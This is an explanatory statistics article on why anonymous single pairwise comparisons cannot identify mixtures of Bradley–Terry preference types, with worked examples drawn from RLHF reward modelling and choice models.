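# Why single pairwise comparisons cannot identify mixtures of preference types

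## Pairwise comparisons, preference types and identifiability

A pairwise comparison is a person's answer to which of two items they prefer. The items can be soft drinks, election candidates, photographs or two replies from a chatbot. Psychologists have used these answers since the 1920s, and economists, market researchers and AI developers now collect them too. People who answer the same question usually disagree, and one plausible reason is that the population contains several groups with different tastes. Whether researchers can identify those groups, their sizes and the strength of their preferences depends on how they collect the answers. The hardest case is when each person answers only one question.

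People use numerical rating scales differently, a familiar problem that pairwise comparisons avoid. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two people who put three films in the same order, though one rates them 1, 4 and 7 out of ten and the other 7, 8 and 9. Their ratings seem to disagree, but they would give the same answers if asked which film they preferred in each pair.

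Comparisons also matter in AI because they are easy to answer. Developers commonly refine large language models, the programs behind chatbots, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two or more of the model's replies to the same prompt and pick the best. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which assigns a number to each reply, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher without straying far from its earlier behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that people often find it much easier to judge between two replies than to write an ideal one, and that for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single correct reply to imitate. Comparisons are also used to rank finished systems. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people vote between the replies of two models,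 and the operators turn the votes into a ranking with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) finds this approach in many machine-learning leaderboards.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ernst Zermelo introduced this model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry gave it its standard form in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace its uses from sports and psychological testing to RLHF. Each item i has a score sᵢ, and the chance that a person chooses i over j is

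P(i over j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose i scores ln 3 (about 1.10) higher than j. Then e^(−ln 3) equals 1/3, so the chance of choosing i is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of −ln 3 gives 0.25.

Scores enter the formula only through their difference. Two items with scores 0 and ln 3 give the same answer probabilities as two items with scores 100 and 100 + ln 3, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of the scores. Statisticians set the level by convention, for instance by giving one item a score of zero or making all the scores sum to zero. The choice of convention does not affect the probabilities.

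The gaps, however, add up. If A leads B by ln 3 and B leads C by ln 3, then A leads C by 2 ln 3 = ln 9, and the probability of choosing A over C must be 0.9. The probabilities for two of the pairs therefore determine the third. This is a strong assumption about how people choose, and as Fang and colleagues note, it rules out rock–paper–scissors cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

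### Mixtures of preference types

A single set of scores for everybody cannot represent groups with different preferences. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the standard procedure as treating variation between users as noise around a shared ranking. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, observe that RLHF often makes the same assumption about annotators, the people who supply the comparisons.

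The natural way to relax it is to allow several sets of scores. A preference type is a group of people who share one set of item scores, and a mixture is a population made of several preference types in given proportions. Write wₕ for the share of type h in the population and sᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ for the score of item i among people of that type. The pair probability pᵢⱼ, meaning the share of the whole population's answers that favour i over j, is then

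pᵢⱼ = Σₕ wₕ σ(sᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ − sⱼ⁽ʰ⁾),

where the shares wₕ are positive and sum to 1. To read the formula, imagine picking a person at random. With probability wₕ the person belongs to type h, and the Bradley–Terry formula with that type's scores gives the chance that they choose i.

Suppose 60 per cent of people belong to a type for which i scores ln 9 higher than j, and 40 per cent to a type for which i scores ln 3 lower than j. People of the first type choose i with probability 0.9 and people of the second type with probability 0.25, so the pair probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64. The formula averages the probabilities. Averaging the scores first would instead give a mean gap of about 0.88 and a pair probability of σ(0.88) ≈ 0.71.

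Calculating the pair probabilities from the types, as here, takes a line of arithmetic, but recovering the types from the pair probabilities is much harder. Fang and colleagues call these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", and much of the difficulty comes from information missing from the data.

### Anonymous single comparisons

In anonymous single-comparison data, each person gives only one answer, or nothing shows which answers came from the same person. Zhang and colleagues study mixtures under this restriction and list how earlier work avoided it. Some researchers assumed that every user compares every pair. Others assumed complete rankings, or batches of comparisons known to come from a single type. A ranking of five films from best to worst contains four preferences between neighbouring films, all from one person. With anonymous single comparisons, an answer about films 1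 and 2 and an answer about films 3 and 4 may come from people of different types, and nothing in the data shows whether they do.

The mixture formula also assumes that the same mix of types answers every pair, since the shares wₕ have no subscript for the pair. Which pair a person sees must therefore not depend on their type. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, make this assumption by drawing each annotator from one distribution of hidden types, whatever the question. Fang and colleagues note that most statistical work on comparisons makes a related assumption, that the choice of which objects to compare is independent of their scores.

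The assumption can fail, for example on a film site where visitors choose their own comparisons. Horror fans will mostly compare horror films, so the answers about horror films will reflect a different mix of tastes from the answers about comedies. Assigning pairs at random prevents this, because each pair then goes to a similar mix of people. If the assumption fails in some unknown way, the types are no easier to recover, since their shares may vary from pair to pair and even more populations fit the same data. It is therefore fair to make the assumption when asking whether anonymous single comparisons can reveal types at all.

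### Identification and estimation

If 60 people out of 100 prefer i to j, the share in the whole population could easily be 0.55 or 0.65, because the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.05. With 10,000 people, the standard error drops to about 0.005. This uncertainty is an estimation problem, and collecting more answers reduces it.

Identification concerns what would stay unknown even with infinitely many answers. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the idea in economics, Lewbel (2018) asks whether someone who knew the entire population behind the data would then know the quantity of interest, and stresses that this question comes before any question about estimation. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, start from the same hypothetical and conclude that if a quantity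 fails this test, no method can be relied on to converge on its true value as the sample grows. For anonymous single comparisons, the question is what else someone could work out if they knew every pair probability exactly.

Identifiability depends on observational equivalence. Two populations are observationally equivalent if they give every possible dataset of a given kind the same probability. Economists met the problem early in market data, because one record of prices and quantities can fit many different pairs of supply and demand curves. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with recognising it in 1915, when Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. Equivalence depends on the kind of data, and Saravanan and colleagues define it separately for each way of collecting answers. Two populations that no set of anonymous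 single comparisons could separate may be easy to tell apart once each person answers twice.

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent populations. For example, the median height of a country's adults is identifiable from the heights of randomly chosen adults, because the distribution of heights determines the median. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) states this definition for any function of a model's parameters. Because the definition applies to one quantity at a time, some features of a population can be identifiable even when the population as a whole is not. Under the mixture formula, the pair probabilities are identifiable for every pair that people compare, but the underlying types may not be.

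Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data confine it to a range but do not determine its value. In Lewbel's example, if spending records show that households spend an average of 30 per cent of their budgets on food, the average share for clothing must lie between 0 and 70 per cent. More records of food spending cannot narrow this range, but the records do rule out a clothing share of 80 per cent. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) warns against treating a range as no information, and the warning applies to preference types as much as to cause and effect.

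A quantity is generically identifiable if it is identifiable for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, where a random draw from a continuous distribution lands with probability zero. For example, two lines in a plane cross at exactly one point unless they are parallel, and lines with randomly drawn slopes are parallel with probability zero. The crossing point is therefore generically identifiable from the two equations.

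This weaker standard is useful in practice. Statisticians had long applied a family of mixture models to tasks such as classifying bacteria, even though the models were known to be non-identifiable in the strict sense. Allman and colleagues proved that, with enough yes-or-no measurements on each specimen, identifiability fails only on a set of parameter values of measure zero. Their result relies on many measurements per specimen, whereas anonymous single comparisons provide only one answer per person. Even with generic identifiability, estimation can be difficult. When two lines are nearly parallel, a small error in one slope moves their crossing point a long way. Lewbel describes a similar problem, called weak identification, for models that are close to non-identifiable.

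Mixtures are also ambiguous in how their types are labelled, but this is harmless. In the example above, swapping the labels of the 60 per cent and 40 per cent groups changes nobody's answers. A mixture of H types with different scores always has H! such descriptions (two for two types, six for three). Allman and colleagues call this label swapping and accept recovery up to a relabelling, and Zhang and colleagues adopt the same standard. Both papers also take the number of types as given, which is a more serious limitation because a researcher with real data would seldom know it.

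Suppose a population consists of several Bradley–Terry types, and the pair a person sees does not depend on their type. The identifiability question is whether the exact pair probabilities for all pairs of items are enough to determine each type's score gaps and its share of the population, up to relabelling the types.

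## One answer per person yields one probability per pair

Anonymous single comparisons reveal only the pair probabilities, because a choice between two items can carry very little information about the person who made it. We can therefore ask whether exact pair probabilities determine the types.

### From single answers to win counts

Suppose a researcher draws people at random from a large population, shows each of them one randomly chosen pair of items and records the answer. The researcher cannot see anyone's type.

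If the researcher knew the type of a person comparing items i and j, that type's scores would give the chance of each answer. If the type is unknown, the person chooses i with the pair probability pᵢⱼ and j with probability 1 − pᵢⱼ, so one number determines the whole distribution of the answer.

Some other kinds of data can reveal types even when each person answers only once. If half the population reports numbers around 3 and the other half numbers around 8, the histogram has two humps, one for each group. Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that all finite mixtures of normal distributions (bell curves) are identifiable. But a histogram of choices between two items has only two bars, and mixing types can only raise one bar and lower the other.

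Because the researcher draws people independently, the probabilities of their answers multiply. Write nᵢⱼ for the number of people who saw the pair i and j, and Wᵢⱼ for the number of them who chose i. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed answers viewed as a function of the unknown population, is

L = ∏ pᵢⱼ^(Wᵢⱼ) × (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(nᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ),

where the product runs over all pairs that people compared. The types' shares and scores enter only through pᵢⱼ, and the answers enter only through the win counts Wᵢⱼ. The researcher could delete the list of individual answers, keep the counts and lose no information about the population. Two populations with the same pair probabilities give the same value of L for every possible dataset, so they are observationally equivalent.

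*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits several preference types to rankings of chatbot replies by maximising a sum over the rankings. Each term is the logarithm of a weighted average over types. When each ranking is a single comparison, each weighted average equals pᵢⱼ or 1 − pᵢⱼ, and the sum is the logarithm of L. This is easy to miss because the formula still contains types and has a separate term for each ranking, so it seems that each respondent's answer could reveal a type.

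The argument no longer holds once the researcher can link two answers to the same person. Suppose type h chooses i over j with probability qₕ and k over l with probability rₕ. The share of people who choose both i and k is Σₕ wₕqₕrₕ, an average of products, which generally differs from the product of the two pair probabilities. The difference carries information about the types, but it cannot be calculated from one answer per person.

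Saravanan and colleagues prove the same collapse for any distribution of hidden types and any choice probabilities within each type, so it does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. They also allow for people who have no preference and pick at random when forced to choose.

### One pair, three populations

Take a single pair, A and B, with a pair probability of 0.60. Here are three populations that produce it.

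| Population | Who is in it | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Everyone chooses A with chance 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Decided | 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Leaning | Half choose A with chance 0.9, half with chance 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 |

In Bradley–Terry terms, everyone in the uniform population scores A higher than B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In the leaning population, one type scores A higher by ln 9, or about 2.20, and another scores B higher by about 0.85. The decided population is a limiting case because σ never reaches 1, but a gap of 10 already gives a 0.99995 probability of choosing the higher-scored option.

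The difference between the two populations matters when choosing one item for everybody, because A is a mildly better choice for every person in the uniform population but always the wrong choice for 40 per cent of people in the decided population.

If we ask a million people from each population, the number who choose A follows a binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in a fixed number of independent coin tosses) with a million tosses and a chance of 0.6. The average is 600,000 and the standard deviation is about 490. Any particular list of answers also has the same probability in all three populations. If the list contains W choices of A, that probability is 0.6^W × 0.4^(1,000,000 − W).

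Results vary as much in the decided population, where nobody wavers, as in one where people do, because the random choice of respondents adds exactly as much variation as the absence of wavering removes. The distributions are identical, so no statistical test can tell the two populations apart. Saravanan and colleagues show that any test that tries to must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, which is no better than tossing a coin.

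Any population whose individual chances average 0.6 fits as well as these three. For example, the population could be split evenly between people with chance 0.6 + d and people with chance 0.6 − d, for any d from 0 to 0.4. When the pair probability is one half, two equal-sized groups with opposite tastes cannot be distinguished from a population in which no one has a preference.

### The binomial threshold

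Statisticians worked out in the 1960s how many answers per person would remove this ambiguity. They studied mixtures of binomial distributions, in which each person makes n independent tries with a chance of success that depends on a hidden type. For preferences, this corresponds to asking everyone the same question n times. Blischke (1962) constructed estimators for two types in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*, and a year later Teicher pointed out that binomial mixtures in general are not identifiable.

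A mixture of k binomials with n trials each and different success probabilities is identifiable, up to relabelling, if and only if n is at least 2k − 1. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) attributes this result to Teicher's 1963 paper, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites both Teicher's paper and a 1964 paper by Blischke.

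*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains by counting why the condition is necessary. A person who answers n times can choose A anywhere from 0 to n times, so the data consist of n + 1 shares of people, one for each possible count. Only n of these are free because they sum to 1. A mixture of k types has k chances of choosing A and k − 1 free type shares, or 2k − 1 unknowns. If n is smaller than 2k − 1, there are more unknowns than equations. It is harder to prove that enough equations always determine the mixture, a result the same source credits to a 1961 paper by Teicher.

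Let q be a person's chance of choosing A. If each person answers n times, the answers identify the population averages of q, q² and so on up to qⁿ, but nothing more about how q varies between people. If each person answers once, the answers identify only the average of q, which is the pair probability.

Two answers per person are still too few to identify a mixture of two types. In the leaning population, 45 per cent of people would choose A both times, 30 per cent once and 25 per cent never. The percentages are the same in a population where 80 per cent of people choose A with probability 0.75 each time and the other 20 per cent never choose it. A third answer distinguishes the two populations, because 37.8 per cent of the leaning population would choose A all three times, compared with 33.75 per cent of the other.

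With n = 1, the threshold allows k = 1. A researcher who assumes everyone is alike can therefore estimate their shared probability from single answers, and will get 0.6. But the researcher can't use those answers to test the assumption, because the decided and leaning populations would give the same estimate.

Asking for a more detailed response than a choice between two items does not, in general, reduce the number of answers needed from each person. In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) consider observations of any kind, collected in groups that are each known to come from a single type. They prove that 2k − 1 observations per group are enough to identify every mixture of k types, and that for every k, some mixture cannot be identified from 2k − 2. Particular families of distributions can need far fewer, as Teicher's result for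 bell curves shows.

The threshold treats each pair of items separately. Bradley–Terry scores connect the pairs, because a type's score for A affects its answers about both A against B and A against C. This gives a researcher more equations, and Fang and colleagues report that two Bradley–Terry types are generically identifiable from a complete table of pair probabilities for five or more items.

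### More people and prior beliefs

Collecting more answers cannot distinguish the three populations, because all three have a pair probability of 0.6. For the pair above, more answers only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise, with a standard error of about 0.0005 for a million people and 0.00005 for a hundred million.

The same problem appears with coins. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) analyzes how well one can recover the distribution of biases among N coins by tossing each coin t times. The error is the smallest average shift in the biases that would turn the estimated distribution into the true one. When t is small relative to the logarithm of N, the best achievable error is of order 1/t, and adding coins does not reduce it.

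In the preference example, turning the uniform population into the decided one means moving 60 per cent of people from 0.6 up to 1 and the rest from 0.6 down to 0, an average shift of 0.48. Any single estimate must therefore be at least 0.24 away from one of the two populations, however many people answered. A second observation of each person or coin can distinguish populations that look the same after one. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives the example of coins tossed twice each, with two heads, two tails and the two mixed orders each turning up about a quarter of the time. Almost all of those coins must be nearly fair, but if each had been tossed only once, half could have had two heads and the other half two tails.

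Another response is to add a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible population before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two populations by the ratio of their likelihoods, and for observationally equivalent populations this ratio is always 1. A researcher who initially thinks the uniform population is nine times as probable as the leaning one will still think so after a million answers. Software can report a single best estimate, but the choice among the populations that fit the data depends on the prior.

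*Mixtures of Experts Models* illustrates this with a simulation of two types, with chances of about 0.27 and 0.82, and two datasets of 500 answers each. In the first dataset, 100 people answer five times each, which is enough to identify two types. The posterior (the updated probabilities) concentrates around the true values, apart from harmless swapping of labels. In the second, 250 people answer twice each, and the posterior spreads along curves of equivalent populations. More people would make these curves sharper but would not shrink them to points. With one answer per person, the range of equivalent populations is even wider.

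A researcher can have good grounds for a prior that favours something like the decided population, for example if an earlier study asked people the same question several times and found that they rarely changed their answers. The conclusion about types is then as reliable as the earlier study, and the new answers add only an estimate of the pair probability.

### Why expectation–maximization returns its starting guess

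Researchers usually fit mixtures with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. Chidambaram and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use versions of it to train a separate language model for each type. EM starts from a guess about the types and alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current guess and each person's answers to calculate the probability that the person belongs to each type. The maximization step re-estimates the types, weighting each person's answers by those probabilities.

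The expectation step is an application of Bayes' rule. For a given person, the probability of type h is

γₕ = wₕ × Lₕ / Σₘ wₘ × Lₘ,

where Lₕ is the chance that a member of type h would give all of that person's answers. Lₕ is a product with one factor per answer. If one type is three times as likely as another to give each of five observed answers, the evidence in its favour is 3⁵, or 243 to 1. With one answer it is 3 to 1.

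Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A, and EM starts from the leaning population as its guess. Someone who chose A belongs to the type that favours A with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75. For someone who chose B, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.125. Everyone who chose A gets the same probability, because the data contain nothing else about them.

The maximization step now adds up the weights. The type's new share is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, and its members' new chance of choosing A is 0.6 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.9, which are the values EM started with. EM also leaves the decided population unchanged if it starts there, and two types that start identical stay identical.

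If the starting guess does not fit the data, EM changes it only once. If EM starts with two equally common types that choose A with chances 0.8 and 0.2, the implied pair probability is 0.5. After one round, one type makes up 56 per cent of the population and chooses A with a chance of about 0.86, and the other makes up 44 per cent and chooses A with a chance of about 0.27. The implied pair probability is now 0.6, the observed share, and further rounds change nothing. With a single pair, one round always makes the implied pair probability equal the observed share, and the algorithm stops there. A different starting guess would have produced different groups that fit equally well, so the result is not evidence that these two groups exist.

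With many pairs, EM has more information to use, because each type's scores must account for that type's answers to all of them. But it still assigns the same type probabilities to two people who give the same answer to the same pair, and the likelihood it tries to maximize still depends only on win counts.

Li and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B. Each simulated reply was a list of integers, and each type ranked replies by the integer at its own position in the list, so type 1 used only the first integer. Using EM, they trained the model on between 1,000 and 100,000 rankings and measured how often it assigned new rankings to the right type. When each ranking covered only two replies, the model never fully recovered the types, even with 100,000 rankings, and with three or four types its accuracy was close to random guessing. Accuracy rose when each ranking covered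 more replies.

Part of that failure was unavoidable, because two types often agree about a pair, and then a single answer cannot show which type gave it. If the integers are independent, even someone who knew all three criteria in a three-type population could match only about 58 per cent of single answers to the right type. But random guessing gets 33 per cent, so the near-random result means that the model had also failed to learn the criteria.

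Chidambaram and colleagues found much the same in a simulation where each user compared one pair of phrases and two of the personalities were exact opposites. For those two personalities, the models EM produced were 51.5 and 55.0 per cent accurate, where chance is 50. Models trained with the true types were 76.0 and 77.3 per cent accurate.

### What fitting a model to comparisons recovers

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze comparison data without assuming that scores or types exist. Each record consists of a context (such as a prompt), a winner and a loser. For any two items i and j in a given context, they divide the probability of a record in which i beats j by the total probability of records comparing the two, in either order. The result is the pair probability, the chance that i wins when people compare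 i and j in that context. It does not depend on how often the pair appears. They call the full collection of these probabilities the conditional preference distribution, and identify it as what comparison data encode, however people arrived at their answers.

They also prove what happens when someone fits a single Bradley–Terry model to such data, as developers do when they train a reward model. Training looks for the scores whose predicted pair probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With unlimited data, training finds the real pair probabilities if some set of scores can reproduce them exactly. Otherwise it finds a compromise that gives more weight to the pairs people compared most.

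A single set of Bradley–Terry scores usually cannot match the pair probabilities of a mixture, even when every type follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the population scores A above B by ln 9 and B above C by ln 9, and the other half is indifferent among all three. The pair probabilities are then 0.70 for A over B, 0.70 for B over C and about 0.74 for A over C. Scores that matched the first two would predict about 0.84 for the third. With equal numbers of answers for each pair, the best-fitting scores predict about 0.66, 0.66 and 0.79.

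In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues trained models on pair probabilities that no single set of scores could reproduce. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the scores moved steadily closer to the predicted compromise, with the typical error falling from about 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the pair probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.066. When a single set of scores did fit the population, this error was 0.028 at the largest sample.

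## Groups with opposite tastes cancel out

Comparing more items gives a researcher more pair probabilities. These often help narrow down the preference types, because each type has one set of scores for all the items. They do not help when people have opposite tastes, because their answers offset each other on every pair.

### Two equal groups

The offsetting comes from a symmetry in the function σ. For any gap z,

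σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) + 1/(1 + e^z) = 1.

If one person chooses i over j with probability 0.9, a person with the opposite scores does so with probability 0.1. Let half the population have the item scores θ, and let the other half have the same scores with their signs reversed, −θ. The pair probability is then

0.5 × σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + 0.5 × σ(θⱼ − θᵢ) = 0.5.

The scores cancel, so every pair has probability 0.5 no matter how many items there are or how strong the tastes are. A population in which nobody has any preference also gives 0.5 on every pair.

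Chidambaram and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that comparisons between two replies cannot identify the distribution of tastes among chatbot users. In their model, each reply has a list ψ of measurable features, such as relevance, informativeness and style, and each person has a list β of weights, one per feature. A person's reward from a reply is the weighted sum β·ψ, and they choose reply 1 over reply 2 with probability σ(β·(ψ₁ − ψ₂)). Economists call this the random coefficients logit model because the weights (coefficients) vary from person to person.

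The result is Lemma 4.1 in their paper, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose half the users have weights β and half have weights −β. For any prompt and any two replies, the share choosing reply 1 is

0.5 × σ(β·(ψ₁ − ψ₂)) + 0.5 × σ(−β·(ψ₁ − ψ₂)) = 0.5.

The proof then gives β and −β as the distinct distributions that produce the same probabilities. This wording is loose, since a population where everyone has weights β usually answers differently from one where everyone has weights −β. The argument is sound if it compares two different half-and-half populations, such as one split between β and −β and another split between 2β and −2β, because both give a probability of 0.5 for every comparison.

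The lemma shows only that some populations are impossible to recover, and an exact 50–50 split between exact opposites would be a coincidence. But when the groups are unequal, the smaller one still cancels an equally large part of the other.

### Three populations that give the same answers

Suppose someone ranks three items in the order A, B, C and chooses each item over the next with odds of 3 to 1. Their scores for the items are 2 ln 3, ln 3 and 0. They choose A over B with probability 0.75, B over C with probability 0.75 and A over C with probability 0.9. For someone with the reverse ranking, these probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. Here are three populations built from these tastes.

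- **Opposed:** 70 per cent of people hold the first order and 30 per cent hold the reverse.
- **Part-indifferent:** 40 per cent hold the first order and 60 per cent are indifferent among all three items.
- **Inattentive:** everyone holds the first order, but each person answers at random 60 per cent of the time.

| Population | A over B, and B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 |
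| Part-indifferent | 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 |
| Inattentive | 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 |

The best decision depends on which population a company serves. If it offers only A, everyone in the inattentive population gets their favourite, but 30 per cent of the opposed population get the item they like least.

To see why the numbers agree, match each person who holds the reverse order with someone who holds the first order. The matched people make up 60 per cent of the opposed population, and together they split evenly on every pair, as indifferent people would. The other 40 per cent hold the first order. In general, if a share w of people have a gap z between two items and the rest have a gap −z, the pair probability is

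w σ(z) + (1 − w) σ(−z) = (2w − 1) σ(z) + (2 − 2w) × ½.

The right-hand side describes a population in which a share 2w − 1 have the gap z and everyone else is indifferent. With w = 0.7, the shares are 0.4 and 0.6. The equation holds for every pair, whatever the gap, so the three populations would still match if the researcher added more items with any scores. The opposed and part-indifferent populations each consist of two Bradley–Terry types. They do not contradict the theorem that two such types are generically identifiable, because mixtures in which the types have exactly opposite scores, or one type scores all items equally, form a set of measure zero.

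With a third item, a researcher can test whether everyone shares one set of Bradley–Terry scores and always pays attention. If so, probabilities of 0.60 for A over B and for B over C would mean odds of 1.5 to 1 per step and 2.25 to 1 over two steps, or a probability of 0.69 for A over C. With 10,000 answers per pair, the researcher could easily tell 0.69 from 0.66. The researcher could therefore show that a single set of scores does not fit, but not whether the reason is opposition, indifference or inattention.

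Many other populations also fit. The matched 60 per cent can be any group whose tastes are evenly balanced, such as one where half almost always choose by the first order and half almost always choose by the reverse. Opposite tastes can also combine with random answering. If 80 per cent hold the first order, 20 per cent hold the reverse and everyone answers at random a third of the time, the pair probabilities are again 0.60, 0.60 and 0.66.

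The simulated users of Chidambaram and colleagues have the same 40–60 split. Two opposite personalities each had 30 per cent of the users, and a third had the remaining 40 per cent. The opposites cancelled, so the pair probabilities were the same as if 40 per cent of users had the third personality and 60 per cent were indifferent. A single language model trained on everyone's choices, without trying to find types, matched 66.6 per cent of the third personality's choices, but only 53.2 and 51.2 per cent of the opposites' choices. Expectation–maximization did no better for the third personality, at 65.1 per cent. The training settings list 256 evaluation examples, which would put the standard error of each figure at about three points. The 65.1 and 66.6 are therefore indistinguishable, but both are well above the figures for the opposites.

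### Odd and even parts

Real tastes may not fall into a few types, so the argument needs a version for a continuous spread of weights. Let f(β) be the density of people with weights β, and let z = ψ₁ − ψ₂ be the difference between two items' features. For each β, consider the people with weights β together with the people with weights −β. Their combined contribution to the pair probability is

f(β) σ(β·z) + f(−β) σ(−β·z) = ½ [f(β) + f(−β)] + [f(β) − f(−β)] × [σ(β·z) − ½].

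Summed over all such pairs of weights, the first term equals ½ for every population, because the densities add up to 1. The second term depends on the population only through the difference f(β) − f(−β), so two populations with the same difference at every β have the same pair probabilities for every pair of items.

Any function f of the weights β is the sum of an odd part, (f(β) − f(−β))/2, and an even part, (f(β) + f(−β))/2. Pair probabilities depend only on the odd part, which measures how far people with weights β outnumber people with the opposite weights, −β. The even part measures how many people there are in the two groups together.

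The example populations fit this scheme if A, B and C have a single feature with values 2, 1 and 0. People who hold the first order have weight ln 3, people who hold the reverse have −ln 3 and indifferent people have 0. The odd part at ln 3 is (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2 in the opposed population and (0.4 − 0)/2 = 0.2 in the part-indifferent population. The even parts at ln 3 are 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. Items with no natural features also fit if each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. β is then the person's list of item scores.

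The even part must be at least as large as the absolute value of the odd part, because a density cannot be negative. The excess of people with weights β over people with weights −β is therefore the minimum number of people in the two groups combined, but the true number may be much larger.

### Averages without the spread

How much can someone learn from the odd part if features vary freely? The answer involves the moments of β, which are the population averages of β, β², β³ and so on. With a single feature, the logistic function has the expansion

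σ(βz) = ½ + βz/4 − (βz)³/48 + (βz)⁵/480 − …

There are no even powers of βz, because σ − ½ changes sign when its argument does. Averaging over people gives

P(z) = ½ + E[β] z/4 − E[β³] z³/48 + E[β⁵] z⁵/480 − …,

where E denotes the population average. The slope of P at z = 0 is E[β]/4, which reveals the average weight. The third derivative at z = 0 is −E[β³]/8, which reveals the third moment, and so on through the odd moments. The second moment, E[β²], does not appear anywhere in the formula.

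Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, use this method of reading moments off derivatives for a general choice model. They assume that people's weights are independent of the features they see, and that the features vary continuously in some region around zero, however small. For a choice between one product and not buying, which has the same form as a pairwise comparison, they find that the odd derivatives are non-zero and the even ones are zero. The even derivatives are no longer zero once there are at least two products and the option of not buying, so choices among three options can identify even moments that pairwise comparisons cannot.

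The second moment matters because it measures how much tastes vary. The opposed and part-indifferent populations have the same average weight, 0.4 × ln 3 ≈ 0.44, and the same third moment, about 0.53. But the second moment is 1.21 in the opposed population and 0.48 in the part-indifferent one, so the standard deviations of the weights are about 1.01 and 0.54. The smallest second moment compatible with this odd part is 0.48, and there is no largest. If the 60 per cent who are indifferent were instead split evenly between weights of 10 and −10, the second moment would be about 60 and the pair probabilities would not change.

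With several features, the average of a product such as β₁β₂ is also an even moment. Suppose the features are humour and brevity. Single comparisons can show how much people like each one on average, but in general they cannot show whether the same people like both. Much of the purpose of looking for types is to learn which tastes go together.

Bajari and colleagues get around the problem by assuming that people's weights on different features are statistically independent. Then E[β₁β₂²] = E[β₁] × E[β₂²], so dividing one odd moment, E[β₁β₂²], by another, E[β₁], gives the missing second moment, E[β₂²], provided that E[β₁] is not zero. This assumption is a serious limitation when the aim is to find preference types. If one group likes humour and brevity and another dislikes both, the weights are not independent, and the method gives a wrong answer.

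Cancellation also requires that people share no lean towards one of the positions. Suppose everyone leans towards the reply shown first, which triples their odds of choosing it. If A and C each appear first half the time, people choose the first item 61 per cent of the time in the opposed population and 69 per cent in the part-indifferent population, because the lean has less effect on people with strong preferences. This difference distinguishes the populations only if the lean is unrelated to people's tastes. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, use a similar independence assumption to recover the moments of tastes in a broad class of choice models.

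Estimating even the odd moments can take a great deal of data, because the derivatives at zero determine them exactly only if the pair probabilities are known exactly. At a feature difference of 2, the pair probability is 0.66 for the opposed population and 0.71 for a population in which everyone has the average weight of 0.44. At a difference of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.5536 and 0.5547, and a researcher would need roughly 800,000 answers for that gap to reach twice the standard error.

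### People who never waver

The cancellation can occur even without logistic noise, which can make a careless person with strong tastes resemble a careful person with weak ones. Gautier and Kitamura (2012), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, study people who make no errors given their weights β. Each person chooses the first option whenever β·x is at least zero, where x describes the choice on offer. Doubling someone's weights changes none of their answers, so only the direction of β matters. Gautier and Kitamura therefore treat each person as a point on a sphere, or on a circle if there are two weights.

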